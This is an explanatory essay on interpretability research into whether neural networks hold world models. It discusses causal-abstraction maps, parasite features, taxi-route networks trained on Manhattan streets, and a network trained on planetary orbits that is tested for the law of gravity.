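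An alignment map can translate each of the eight patterns into three facts: whether the lamp is on, whether the first press happened, and whether the curtain is open. Suppose the input is "Pressed. Pressed. Curtain closed", for which the answer is "dark". The three facts are *off*, *pressed* and *closed*. If we replace *off* with *on* from another record, the only record that fits is "Pressed. Not pressed. Curtain closed". Reversing the map therefore switches on the activation for that record, and the network correctly answers "bright". Every other swap also gives the right answer, so the lookup network scores 100 per cent, even though only the map computes the lamp's state from the presses.

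Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
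- The network solves the task correctly when nobody edits it.

The proof generalises the trick with the lookup network. Because no two inputs share the same activations, φ can be built to identify the input, run the algorithm on it and store the result as one of the new numbers. After a swap, the inverse of φ can map the numbers to activations that make the network give the required answer. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist. The assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a language model with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

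The last assumption excludes networks that can't do the task, but in practice even these networks can pass. On a version of the puzzle about pairs, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80 per cent accuracy with a randomly initialised network, where guessing would score about half. They used a neural network of up to ten layers as the map.

They got even higher scores with language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. Models with random weights scored nearly 100 per cent on swaps of this variable, although they couldn't do the task at all. A high score on swaps therefore isn't enough to show that a network uses an algorithm or has a world model.

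### Two older triviality arguments

Philosophers have faced this problem before. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts but not what the parts or the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman objected a year later that this would tell us almost nothing, because any collection of things has some relation with a given structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, if three pebbles are labelled A, B and C, the list of pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C) counts as a relation, and it has the same structure as "is taller than" among three people of different heights. So if Russell was right, we could learn only how many things the world contained. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

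The claim that *some* function maps a network's activations to a game board is trivial for the same reason, unless we restrict which functions count. Newman's objection applies most directly to probes, because it is only about correspondence.

*A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Hilary Putnam's theorem that every ordinary open system carries out every computation that has a finite number of states and no input or output. Suppose a computation alternates between two states, A and B, each lasting a minute, for four minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so its conditions in those four minutes, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, are all different. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the computation does.

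The usual reply, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises, is that whether a system performs a computation depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, as well as on the states it went through. A calculator that has just added 2 and 3 would have given 9 if somebody had entered 4 and 5. Putnam's definition doesn't determine what the rock would have done if it had started in B. David Chalmers developed this reply in the 1990s. In his account, a computation's state has several parts, and each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The causal relations between those physical parts must also match the computation's rules.

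Interchange interventions test much of what Chalmers asked for, because they check what happens in states that the original input didn't produce. The theorem shows that this isn't enough if the map is unrestricted. Unlike a rock, a network has outputs to get right, but it also has many real causal connections between activations and outputs, and a complicated map can use them to make the network appear to implement any algorithm.

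Requiring each variable to have a separate part of the network would rule out many such maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that two descriptions can agree about the effects of every intervention without establishing where in the network each variable is. But requiring each variable to have its own neurons would also rule out trained networks in which a simple rotation reveals the variables. The restriction has to allow rotations but exclude maps that themselves perform the computation attributed to the network.

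### Restricting the map to linear functions

Linear maps are the usual compromise. A linear map can't compute the lamp's state from the two presses, so if a rotation reveals that state, something must have combined the presses before the rotation. In the experiments with names, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps scored higher as the 410-million-weight model learned the task, and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

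But linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a false grammar rule in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one ("The woman next to the counter are"). No competent model of English follows this rule, but a linear map can make one appear to.

To see how, suppose one activation, g, is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the rest of the network ignores it. Another, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Both "man" and "woman" are singular, so n is −1 for each. We can also describe the activations by u = n + g and v = n − g, which are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled.

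| | g | n | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 | singular |
| Woman | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | singular |
| Man, with u from the woman | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | plural |

The network never uses g, yet copying u from the woman to the man changes the verb to the plural, as it would if the network used gender to choose the verb. This happens because the map has joined a direction that only distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that invertible linear maps can produce one whenever two such directions exist and the inputs cluster tightly enough, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

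Their second example is more worrying, because a researcher might well believe it. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, gets over 99 per cent of such sums right. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations alone didn't do this reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two numbers did. Sutter and colleagues found that, in the plane of those two numbers, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along the other changed the answer by ten. When they deleted both numbers, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.1 after deleting two random directions. The model evidently has another way of getting the right answer, although later layers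 might partly make up for a deletion.

### Can the preference for linear maps be justified?

One argument for linear maps is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can directly use information that is available as a weighted sum. Another is that linear maps have worked well so far. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a recurring observation that concepts behave approximately like directions in a network's activations, although the match is seldom perfect in real networks. Geiger and colleagues wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that had been shown to have both a causal role and a nonlinear code.

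Some smaller networks are exceptions. Geiger and colleagues describe some that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols and stored the whole sequence as a single sum. The direction of each term in the sum identified a symbol, and its size gave the symbol's position, so the third symbol had no fixed direction of its own. Researchers have also found a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle, which is a milder exception because two weighted sums are enough to locate a point on a circle.

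A researcher who allows only linear maps can't use their success to show that networks store everything linearly, because a nonlinear code would have gone unnoticed. Sutter and colleagues (2025) lean towards the linear view but admit that they couldn't justify this formally. They call the choice a dilemma because linear maps may miss real variables, while unrestricted maps will find any variable at all.

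Preferring linear maps seems justified because it limits what the researcher's map can compute, whether or not networks store most things linearly. If a linear map from the network's activations succeeds where a linear map from the input fails, the network has probably done the nonlinear part of the computation. If the map from the activations fails, we learn much less, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT showed. A nonlinear map can still be good evidence if it is much simpler than the computation it is supposed to reveal, but there is no agreed way to measure that.

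### New cases and random edits

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Researchers still have to find it from a limited number of examples, and a map that works like a lookup table should fail on other examples. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps did score low on sentences with names that weren't in the maps' training data. But the same maps did very well on new sentences with familiar names, even in random models. Parasite features also passed on held-out sentences and sums. New cases are therefore a useful test only if they differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the proposed variable. Othello boards that no legal game can reach are a good example.

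Controls with random or absurd edits address other possibilities:

| Control | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|
| Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network | The map can produce the effect without any help from training |
| Fit it to an algorithm that the network can't be using | The map can make any algorithm appear to fit |
| Edit a random direction by the same amount | Any disturbance of that size would change the output in the same way |
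| Delete the supposed variable, and compare with deleting random directions | The variable can control the output but plays little part in normal running |

The first control would have exposed the nonlinear maps, and the last cast doubt on the carry in Llama 3.1. The second is the counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's random labels, and the rule about men and women is an example of it. A random edit is the weakest of the four controls because the parasite features would pass it easily. Editing the direction that controls the verb changes the verb, which most random edits don't do.

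### Choosing the variables in advance

Newman's objection no longer applies if we specify the relation before looking for it. When we say that one person is taller than another, we claim more than that some relation orders them. Similarly, the rules of Othello define the board independently of any network, so a researcher can't change it to fit the activations. Describing the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" was a second attempt, but few other descriptions are as simple.

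Having independent grounds to look for a variable is not enough. The carry is an obvious variable to look for in addition, since it is part of the method taught in school, but the map still found a parasite. It helps more to fit a map only to read a variable and then use the same map to edit it, as Nanda and colleagues did.

A linear probe can read the lamp's state from the lookup network's eight activations by weighting the four records with the lamp on by 1 and the other four by −1. To try to turn the lamp off, we can subtract δ times these weights from the activations. For any record with the lamp on, the total for "bright" then falls from 1 to 1 − 2δ, and the total for "dark" rises from 0 to 2δ, so the answer changes to "dark" once δ is greater than a quarter. That is correct if the curtain is closed, but if it is open, the room should stay bright. The totals are the same in both cases,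 so no value of δ gives the right answer in both, and the network can't combine the edited lamp with the unedited curtain.

In Othello, whether changing one disc makes a move legal depends on the other discs in the line. When discs were edited in Othello-GPT's activations, the model predicted almost exactly the right moves, even for boards that no legal game could reach. *Parasite Features* warns that a probe might by chance pick out a direction that also controls some unrelated output. But it is much harder to believe that the directions for 64 squares would each, by chance, control the right moves in combination with whatever else was on the board.

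## If a network fails on unfamiliar input, does it lack a world model?

The edits to Othello-GPT's board were persuasive partly because they worked on boards that no legal game can reach. A network that has only fitted its training data should do badly on input that was rare or absent in training, so success there is evidence of more than a fit. But failure on such input doesn't necessarily mean that a network has no world model. Two studies of the same network, which gives directions through Manhattan, show why.

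Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained the network and concluded from its routes that its map of the city was incoherent (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas read and edited the network's activations and found an accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026).

### Telling places apart by the routes that lead from them

Vafa and colleagues consider worlds that have a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street grid. They start from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state exactly when, for every continuation x,

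s₁x is allowed ⇔ s₂x is allowed

Suppose a taxi can reach a corner by driving north and then east, or east and then north. Either way, the same routes are open to it afterwards. If two sequences of moves lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, but that continuation may be several moves long. For instance, the taxi might be able to go north or east from both corner A and corner B, but north and then west only from A. A test that checks only the next move can't tell these corners apart.

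A network that allowed exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence of moves would have recovered the rules completely. Researchers often check only whether a network's top prediction for the next move is legal, and a nearly perfect score on that test can be very weak evidence that the network has learned the rules. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

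They therefore propose two measures that test longer continuations. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, generates 30 continuations after one of them, and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1 per cent. The pair scores 1 if the network accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise.

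The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. It compares the continuations that really separate the two states with the ones that separate them according to the network:

precision = correct separating continuations found by the network / all those it gives

recall = true separating continuations found by the network / all true ones

Suppose exactly two routes, "north, west" and "east, east", are possible for a taxi from corner A but not from corner B. The network accepts "north, west" and "south" after a ride to A and rejects both after a ride to B. Only one of the two routes by which it distinguishes the corners is correct, because "south" is impossible from either, so its precision is 0.5. Its recall is also 0.5, because it misses "east, east", one of the two routes that do distinguish them.

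### Good routes and an impossible city

Vafa and colleagues' map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of travel between neighbouring intersections as a street. Each training example gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north-east, east". They trained one network on the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. They trained another on the shortest routes after randomly lengthening some streets to imitate traffic. They trained a third on 91 million random walks, in which the destination was wherever the walk ended.

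All three networks did very well by the usual standards but less well on the new measures. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96 to 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. Linear probes could also read the taxi's position from the activations.

| Training routes | Next move legal (%) | Position read by probe (%) | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
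|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always distinguished different states, but in half the cases it accepted different continuations after two routes to the same state. When the test covered only the next move, the network's compression score was 100 per cent.

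These scores depend on the 1 per cent threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network's compression rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall falls to 0.11. No threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried made all three scores high for any network. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a related test that doesn't require choosing a threshold.

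Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program followed 6,400 routes and used real streets wherever it could. When a route included a turn that doesn't exist, the program added a new street, choosing the one that best fit the moves that followed. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and many that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. To test whether occasional random errors could explain this, the researchers took correct routes and changed moves at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. This control rules out isolated random errors, but the network could still have a perfect map and go wrong by misjudging its position on it.

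The last test forced the taxi off its route. At each move, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability, while making sure the taxi could still reach its destination in time. The table gives the percentage of rides that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
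| Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

A single detour was apparently enough to make the shortest-path network fail on almost any ride. Its training routes average about 38 moves, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, about 68 per cent of rides that long would contain no detour (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68), and the network completed 66 per cent. The random-walk network performed well until at least half of its moves were open to replacement.

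Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

### Looking for the map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues focused on the random-walk network, which has 48 layers with 1,600 activations each. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection, then identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the average closest to the current activations. At the eighteenth layer, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

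To test whether the network used this position code, they chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. They let the taxi arrive at X, then edited the activations h at the eleventh layer:

h ← h + 1.5u<sub>T</sub> − 1.5u<sub>X</sub>

Here u<sub>T</sub> and u<sub>X</sub> are the two intersections' average activations, minus the average over all intersections. If the network relies on the code, its next move after the edit should be the one that leads from T to the destination. The network made that move in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes, compared with 8 per cent when the edit used random intersections and none without an edit. The researchers had chosen the strength of the edit on those same scenes, so the 93 per cent may be slightly too high. But in another set of almost 25,000 scenes, the edit worked more than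 half the time for 94 per cent of the intersections tested.

The taxi's position is part of the state, and the street map gives the dynamics because it determines where each move leads. Othello-GPT provided good evidence about the state but much less about the dynamics, which makes the evidence about streets especially interesting. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict from the activations which intersection the taxi would reach if it moved that way. For intersections left out of the fitting, the probes identified the correct next intersection for 89.2 per cent of legal moves.

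A probe like this might do some of the calculation itself, because the position codes also contain the intersections' approximate coordinates, and a linear function could use those to estimate what lies one block north. Another test leaves the calculation to the network. The researchers inserted the code for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code increased most afterwards. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

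The network has a separate code for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi's next few moves typically took it within about 18 degrees of that direction. When they deleted it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Making legal turns and heading the right way therefore depend on different parts of the network's activations.

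### How an accurate map can produce illegal turns

To work out the taxi's position at each move, the network relies heavily on its position codes from previous moves. When Beckmann and colleagues removed those earlier codes on rides of about 30 moves, they could read the current position correctly only 14.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent before. The network could therefore have an accurate map and still fail because it locates the taxi wrongly on it.

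The codes for different intersections overlap, so a signal for one intersection partly activates the codes for others, which makes locating the taxi harder. Most of the variation among more than 4,500 intersection codes fits into 244 dimensions. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees; it would be 90 if the codes didn't overlap.

Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength w, and a wrong intersection's code has cosine similarity c with the true one. The signal activates the wrong code with strength c × w, so the wrong code becomes the stronger of the two if noise favours it by more than

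(1 − c) w

For an angle of 48 degrees, c is about 0.67, so a signal of 500 leaves a margin of about 165 and a signal of 250 leaves about 83. Beckmann and colleagues measured signals of roughly 500 in healthy rides and 250 in failing ones, with typical noise between 50 and 90. Because there are thousands of intersections, a wrong one will sometimes score higher than the right one when the signal is weak. The network then favours moves that are legal at the wrong intersection. Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes.

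The signal is weakest late in a ride when the taxi is still far from its destination. The origin and destination were typically only 9 moves apart in the random walks used for training, but typically 32 moves apart in the routes used for the reconstructed map, which joined randomly chosen intersections. On those routes, the taxi was at least 60 moves into the ride with at least 20 still to go 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent on ordinary rides, and 57 per cent of the illegal turns occurred then. Detours have a similar effect, since repeatedly forcing the least likely move usually takes the taxi away from its destination. A single forced move disturbed the position code no more than a move the network had chosen.

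The low compression score has a related explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the network always encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved only the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

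The scoring rule magnifies rare errors. Thirty continuations of 70 moves contain 2,100 moves, and the network fails the pair if it rejects even one. If it had an independent one-in-3,000 chance of rejecting each move, it would fail about half the pairs. So a score of 0.5 needn't mean that the network is wrong about half the city.

Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position code after every move.

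| Test | Unedited network | Correct position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The improvement supports the researchers' account, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed even though they supplied the taxi's correct position throughout. Their edits to failing rides give more specific evidence. Removing the noise in the position code, without strengthening the true signal, cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. Weakening the signal and adding noise could also cause illegal turns on rides that had been going well.

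### Where the earlier verdict holds

Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered a street map only if it accepts every legal route and no illegal ones. The random-walk network doesn't meet this standard, whatever its activations contain. When they redrew the maps using ordinary pairs of origins and destinations, for which more than 95 per cent of routes were valid, the maps still contained impossible streets. A map that combines the errors from 50,000 routes will look bad even if errors are rare, but each route that uses an impossible street is still wrong.

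The reanalysis largely supports their verdict on the other two networks. The table gives percentages from the same tests on all three.

| Training routes | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where the edit usually redirects the taxi | Next intersection read correctly | Detour rides that reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7 | 14.9 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
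| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1 | 16.9 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| Random walks | 99.6 | 94.0 | 89.2 | 63.1 |

The first column makes the shortest-path network look worse than it is. In a separate comparison, Beckmann and colleagues read the taxi's position from the network's activations correctly 92.3 per cent of the time with a trained linear probe, but only 53.9 per cent of the time with averages. The activations therefore contain the taxi's position, but the network seems to make limited use of that information, at least in the forms the researchers tried. Edits along the probe's directions redirected the taxi in only 20.5 per cent of scenes, and edits based on the averages did so in 35.5 per cent. The network does have a working goal compass, which may help to explain how it can find good routes without a good map.

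The amount of training probably doesn't explain the difference, because the noisy shortest-path network processed more tokens (about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data) than the random-walk network (4.7 billion in a single pass). The kind of route seems to matter more. Shortest routes leave out most of the wrong turns a taxi could take, so a network can predict those routes well without encoding where a wrong turn leads.

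Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on small grids of named locations. They trained one network to predict random walks and others to produce shortest paths. When they deleted the activations for all the earlier compass directions from the eighth layer onwards, the random-walk network still completed loops of 4 to 12 moves perfectly, because it had already combined those directions into a position. The shortest-path networks still depended on the directions through all twelve layers.

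The training objective matters too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and fewer failures after detours when a network learns from the shortest routes by predicting several moves at once.

Some of the random-walk network's failures may reflect too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that performance had not levelled off after one pass through the random walks, and they trained smaller networks for six passes. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, one of these networks, trained in the ordinary way, completed 77.5 per cent of detour rides. Intersections were about as easy to read from it as from the larger network, but its position code pointed to the wrong intersection about a third as often. It navigated better mainly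 because it located the taxi more reliably.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a driver called Maha. She is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she has never driven to the school from where she is. If she arrives, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or followed a rule such as "always turn right" that happens to work in that neighbourhood. If she doesn't arrive, she may have no map, or she may have a perfect map but have run into roadworks. Her behaviour alone doesn't determine which explanation is right.

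All four combinations occur among the taxi networks.

| | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | Random-walk network on ordinary rides | The same network late in a ride, far from the destination |
| Poor map | Shortest-path network on ordinary rides | The same network after a detour |

Behaviour can still be strong evidence. A result favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, by the ratio

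P(result | accurate map) / P(result | poor map)

On ordinary rides, both networks succeed about 99 per cent of the time, so success doesn't help us judge whether a network has an accurate map. On the harshest detour test, the random-walk network succeeds on 63.1 per cent of rides and the noisy shortest-path network on 0.2 per cent. If these two are typical of networks with accurate and poor maps, one success favours an accurate map by about 300 to 1, while one failure favours a poor map by only about 2.7 to 1 (99.8 / 36.9). Two networks are far too few to establish the real ratios, but they show why success on a hard, unfamiliar test can be much more informative than failure. A long run of failures is stronger evidence than one, provided they don't all have the same cause unrelated to the map.

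The ratio also depends on what else is unfamiliar about the test. Forcing three-quarters of a taxi's moves makes the ride unusually long and takes the taxi unusually far from its destination, and a network with a good map could fail for either reason. A single detour on an otherwise ordinary ride changes much less, so the shortest-path network's failures at a 1 per cent detour rate are better evidence of a poor map than the random-walk network's failures at 75 per cent.

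Even a measure designed to detect a world model can give a good score for the wrong reason. Beckmann and colleagues trained a network from scratch and found that after 200 training steps its compression score was 0.40, although only 1.8 per cent of its rides in the map test avoided illegal turns. The network often accepted the same wrong continuations after two routes to the same intersection.

### Could this defence excuse any failure?

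If a network can have an accurate map and still make illegal turns, someone could defend any failing network by claiming that it has a map and doesn't use it properly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that this defense works only if another plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than a lack of the ability does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording. We could check that explanation by rewording the question.

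Beckmann and colleagues' defence passes several checks of this kind. Their evidence for the map comes mostly from reading and editing activations on ordinary rides, so it doesn't depend on how they explain the failures. The same methods found only a poor map in the shortest-path networks, so they don't find a good map in every network. Their explanation is also testable. If distance from the destination weakens the position signal, changing only the destination should weaken it too, and it did in 87 per cent of cases. Finally, edits to the position code reduced the illegal turns, while random edits of the same size on detour rides removed at most 9 per cent of the illegal turns' probability.

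Other parts of the account are less certain. The researchers sorted the failures into types after examining them, using cut-offs they chose themselves. Overlap between codes explains only some of the failures. In 29 per cent of the illegal turns in the map test, and 49 per cent of those on detour rides, the strongest wrong code had little overlap with the true one, and the position code had broken down more completely.

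A world model has to contribute to the network's output, so the defence would fail, even with every detail correct, if the map affected the route only when researchers repaired the activations. The random-walk network doesn't have this problem, because editing its position code changes its moves on ordinary rides without any repair. Its world model is local in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, since it meets the requirements for some states of the world and not for others.

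Training the network further on long rides with distant destinations would be a more demanding test of the account. If the map is already good and the network has difficulty locating the taxi, the position signal should become stronger on such rides and illegal turns should become rarer, with little change in how accurately researchers can read the streets. Beckmann and colleagues suggest this training but have not yet tried it.

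## Did a network trained on orbits find the law of gravity or fit the curve?

The tests on the taxi networks all used the task those networks had learned. Another approach is to give a network a new task that depends on the same underlying facts and see whether its earlier training helps it learn or perform that task. Using earlier learning this way is called transfer.

The best-known experiments of this kind use planetary orbits, because astronomers could describe the orbits accurately before they had a law for the force behind them. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that pulls the planet towards the sun and drops to a quarter when the distance doubles. Keyon Vafa, who also led the first Manhattan study, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure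 out the real world?* (2025) that both men's models worked very well on one task, but "what Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

### What if the sun's mass doubled?

Suppose a planet is at distance r = 1 from the sun and moving at speed v = 1.1, at right angles to the line between them. We can choose units in which GM, the gravitational constant times the sun's mass, is 1. The size of the orbit is then given by

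1/a = 2/r − v²/GM

Here a is the semi-major axis, half the length of the ellipse. Since 1/a = 2 − 1.21 = 0.79, a is about 1.27. The planet is at its closest to the sun, and at its farthest it will be about 1.53 away.

Suppose the sun's mass doubles at that moment. The planet has the same position and speed, but GM is 2, so 1/a = 2 − 0.605 = 1.395 and a is about 0.72. The planet is now too slow to stay this far from the sun, so its present position becomes the farthest point of a smaller ellipse, which takes it to within about 0.43 of the sun.

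Someone who had fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions would keep predicting the old orbit after the change. Kepler's description still holds, since the new orbit is also an ellipse with the sun at one focus, but it can't be used to work out which ellipse. Newton's law can, because it includes the sun's mass. By Woodward's standard, that makes it a better explanation, although it doesn't describe what produces the attraction.

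As long as the sun's mass stays the same, the law of gravity and a curve fitted to the orbit predict the same positions. Accurate predictions of ordinary orbits therefore can't show which one a network resembles.

### Teaching the network something new

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights, built like a language model, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a star with between half and five times the sun's mass. The training data listed the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals and totaled 20 billion tokens. The researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each axis into 7,000 bins.

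The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues used a method they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the network further on a small new task and examined how it generalised, rather than reading activations as the probes in the Othello experiments did. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others when several fit the examples.

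In one of their simpler tests, a walker starts on the first of five squares in a row, and a network learns to predict its moves ("left", "right" or "stay"). The researchers then give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on a few sequences of moves, each paired with the label of its final square. "Right, left" and "stay, stay" both end on the first square. If the network generalises by square, learning the label for "right, left" should be enough for it to give the same label to "stay, stay".

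The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two scores:

same-state score = P(same answer | same state)

different-state score = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

The same-state and different-state scores are both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that always answered 1 would get a perfect same-state score but a different-state score of 0.

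An orbit's state consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates for the planet's position relative to the star, and two for its relative velocity. Two inputs almost never have exactly the same state, so Vafa and colleagues used labels that were weighted sums of the six numbers. They compared the network's answers with those of a simple reference model given the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

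### A different law for each sample

Next, they trained the network further to predict gravitational force. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the positions, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers.

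| Sample of solar systems | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's, and r is the distance between them. Three of the five formulas don't include the distance, so in those the force would stay the same wherever the planet went. When the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a reference model that received the true state, they found Newton's law every time.

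Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but this reads too much into the formulas. All five samples were drawn at random from one network's predictions on one set of test systems. If those predictions had followed any simple law, the search should have found roughly the same formula each time. The variety suggests that the predictions followed no simple law.

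The comparison with the reference model is also uneven. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which the reference model received as an input. The network can't infer that mass from the positions, because no planet in these simulations has more than a thousandth of the sun's mass, and a mass that small hardly affects the planet's path. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two force values from each test system in the extra training.

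Two other tests suggest that the missing mass isn't the main problem. The researchers trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the search still found a wrong formula, m₁/e^r. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass.

They also tried a small version of the experiment on three chatbots from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most answers were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems and these models are now old.

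### The row of squares and the Othello board

The inductive bias probe gave mixed results on the row of squares and poor ones on Othello. The table compares a network that had learned to predict moves with one of the same design with no earlier training.

| Task | Earlier training | Same-state score | Different-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five squares | None | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five squares | Predicting moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
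| Othello | None | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Predicting moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Before the extra training, the networks' top predictions were always legal for the squares and legal 99.9 per cent of the time for Othello. The scores were high for rows of two or three squares and fell as the rows got longer. Four other kinds of network did better on the squares.

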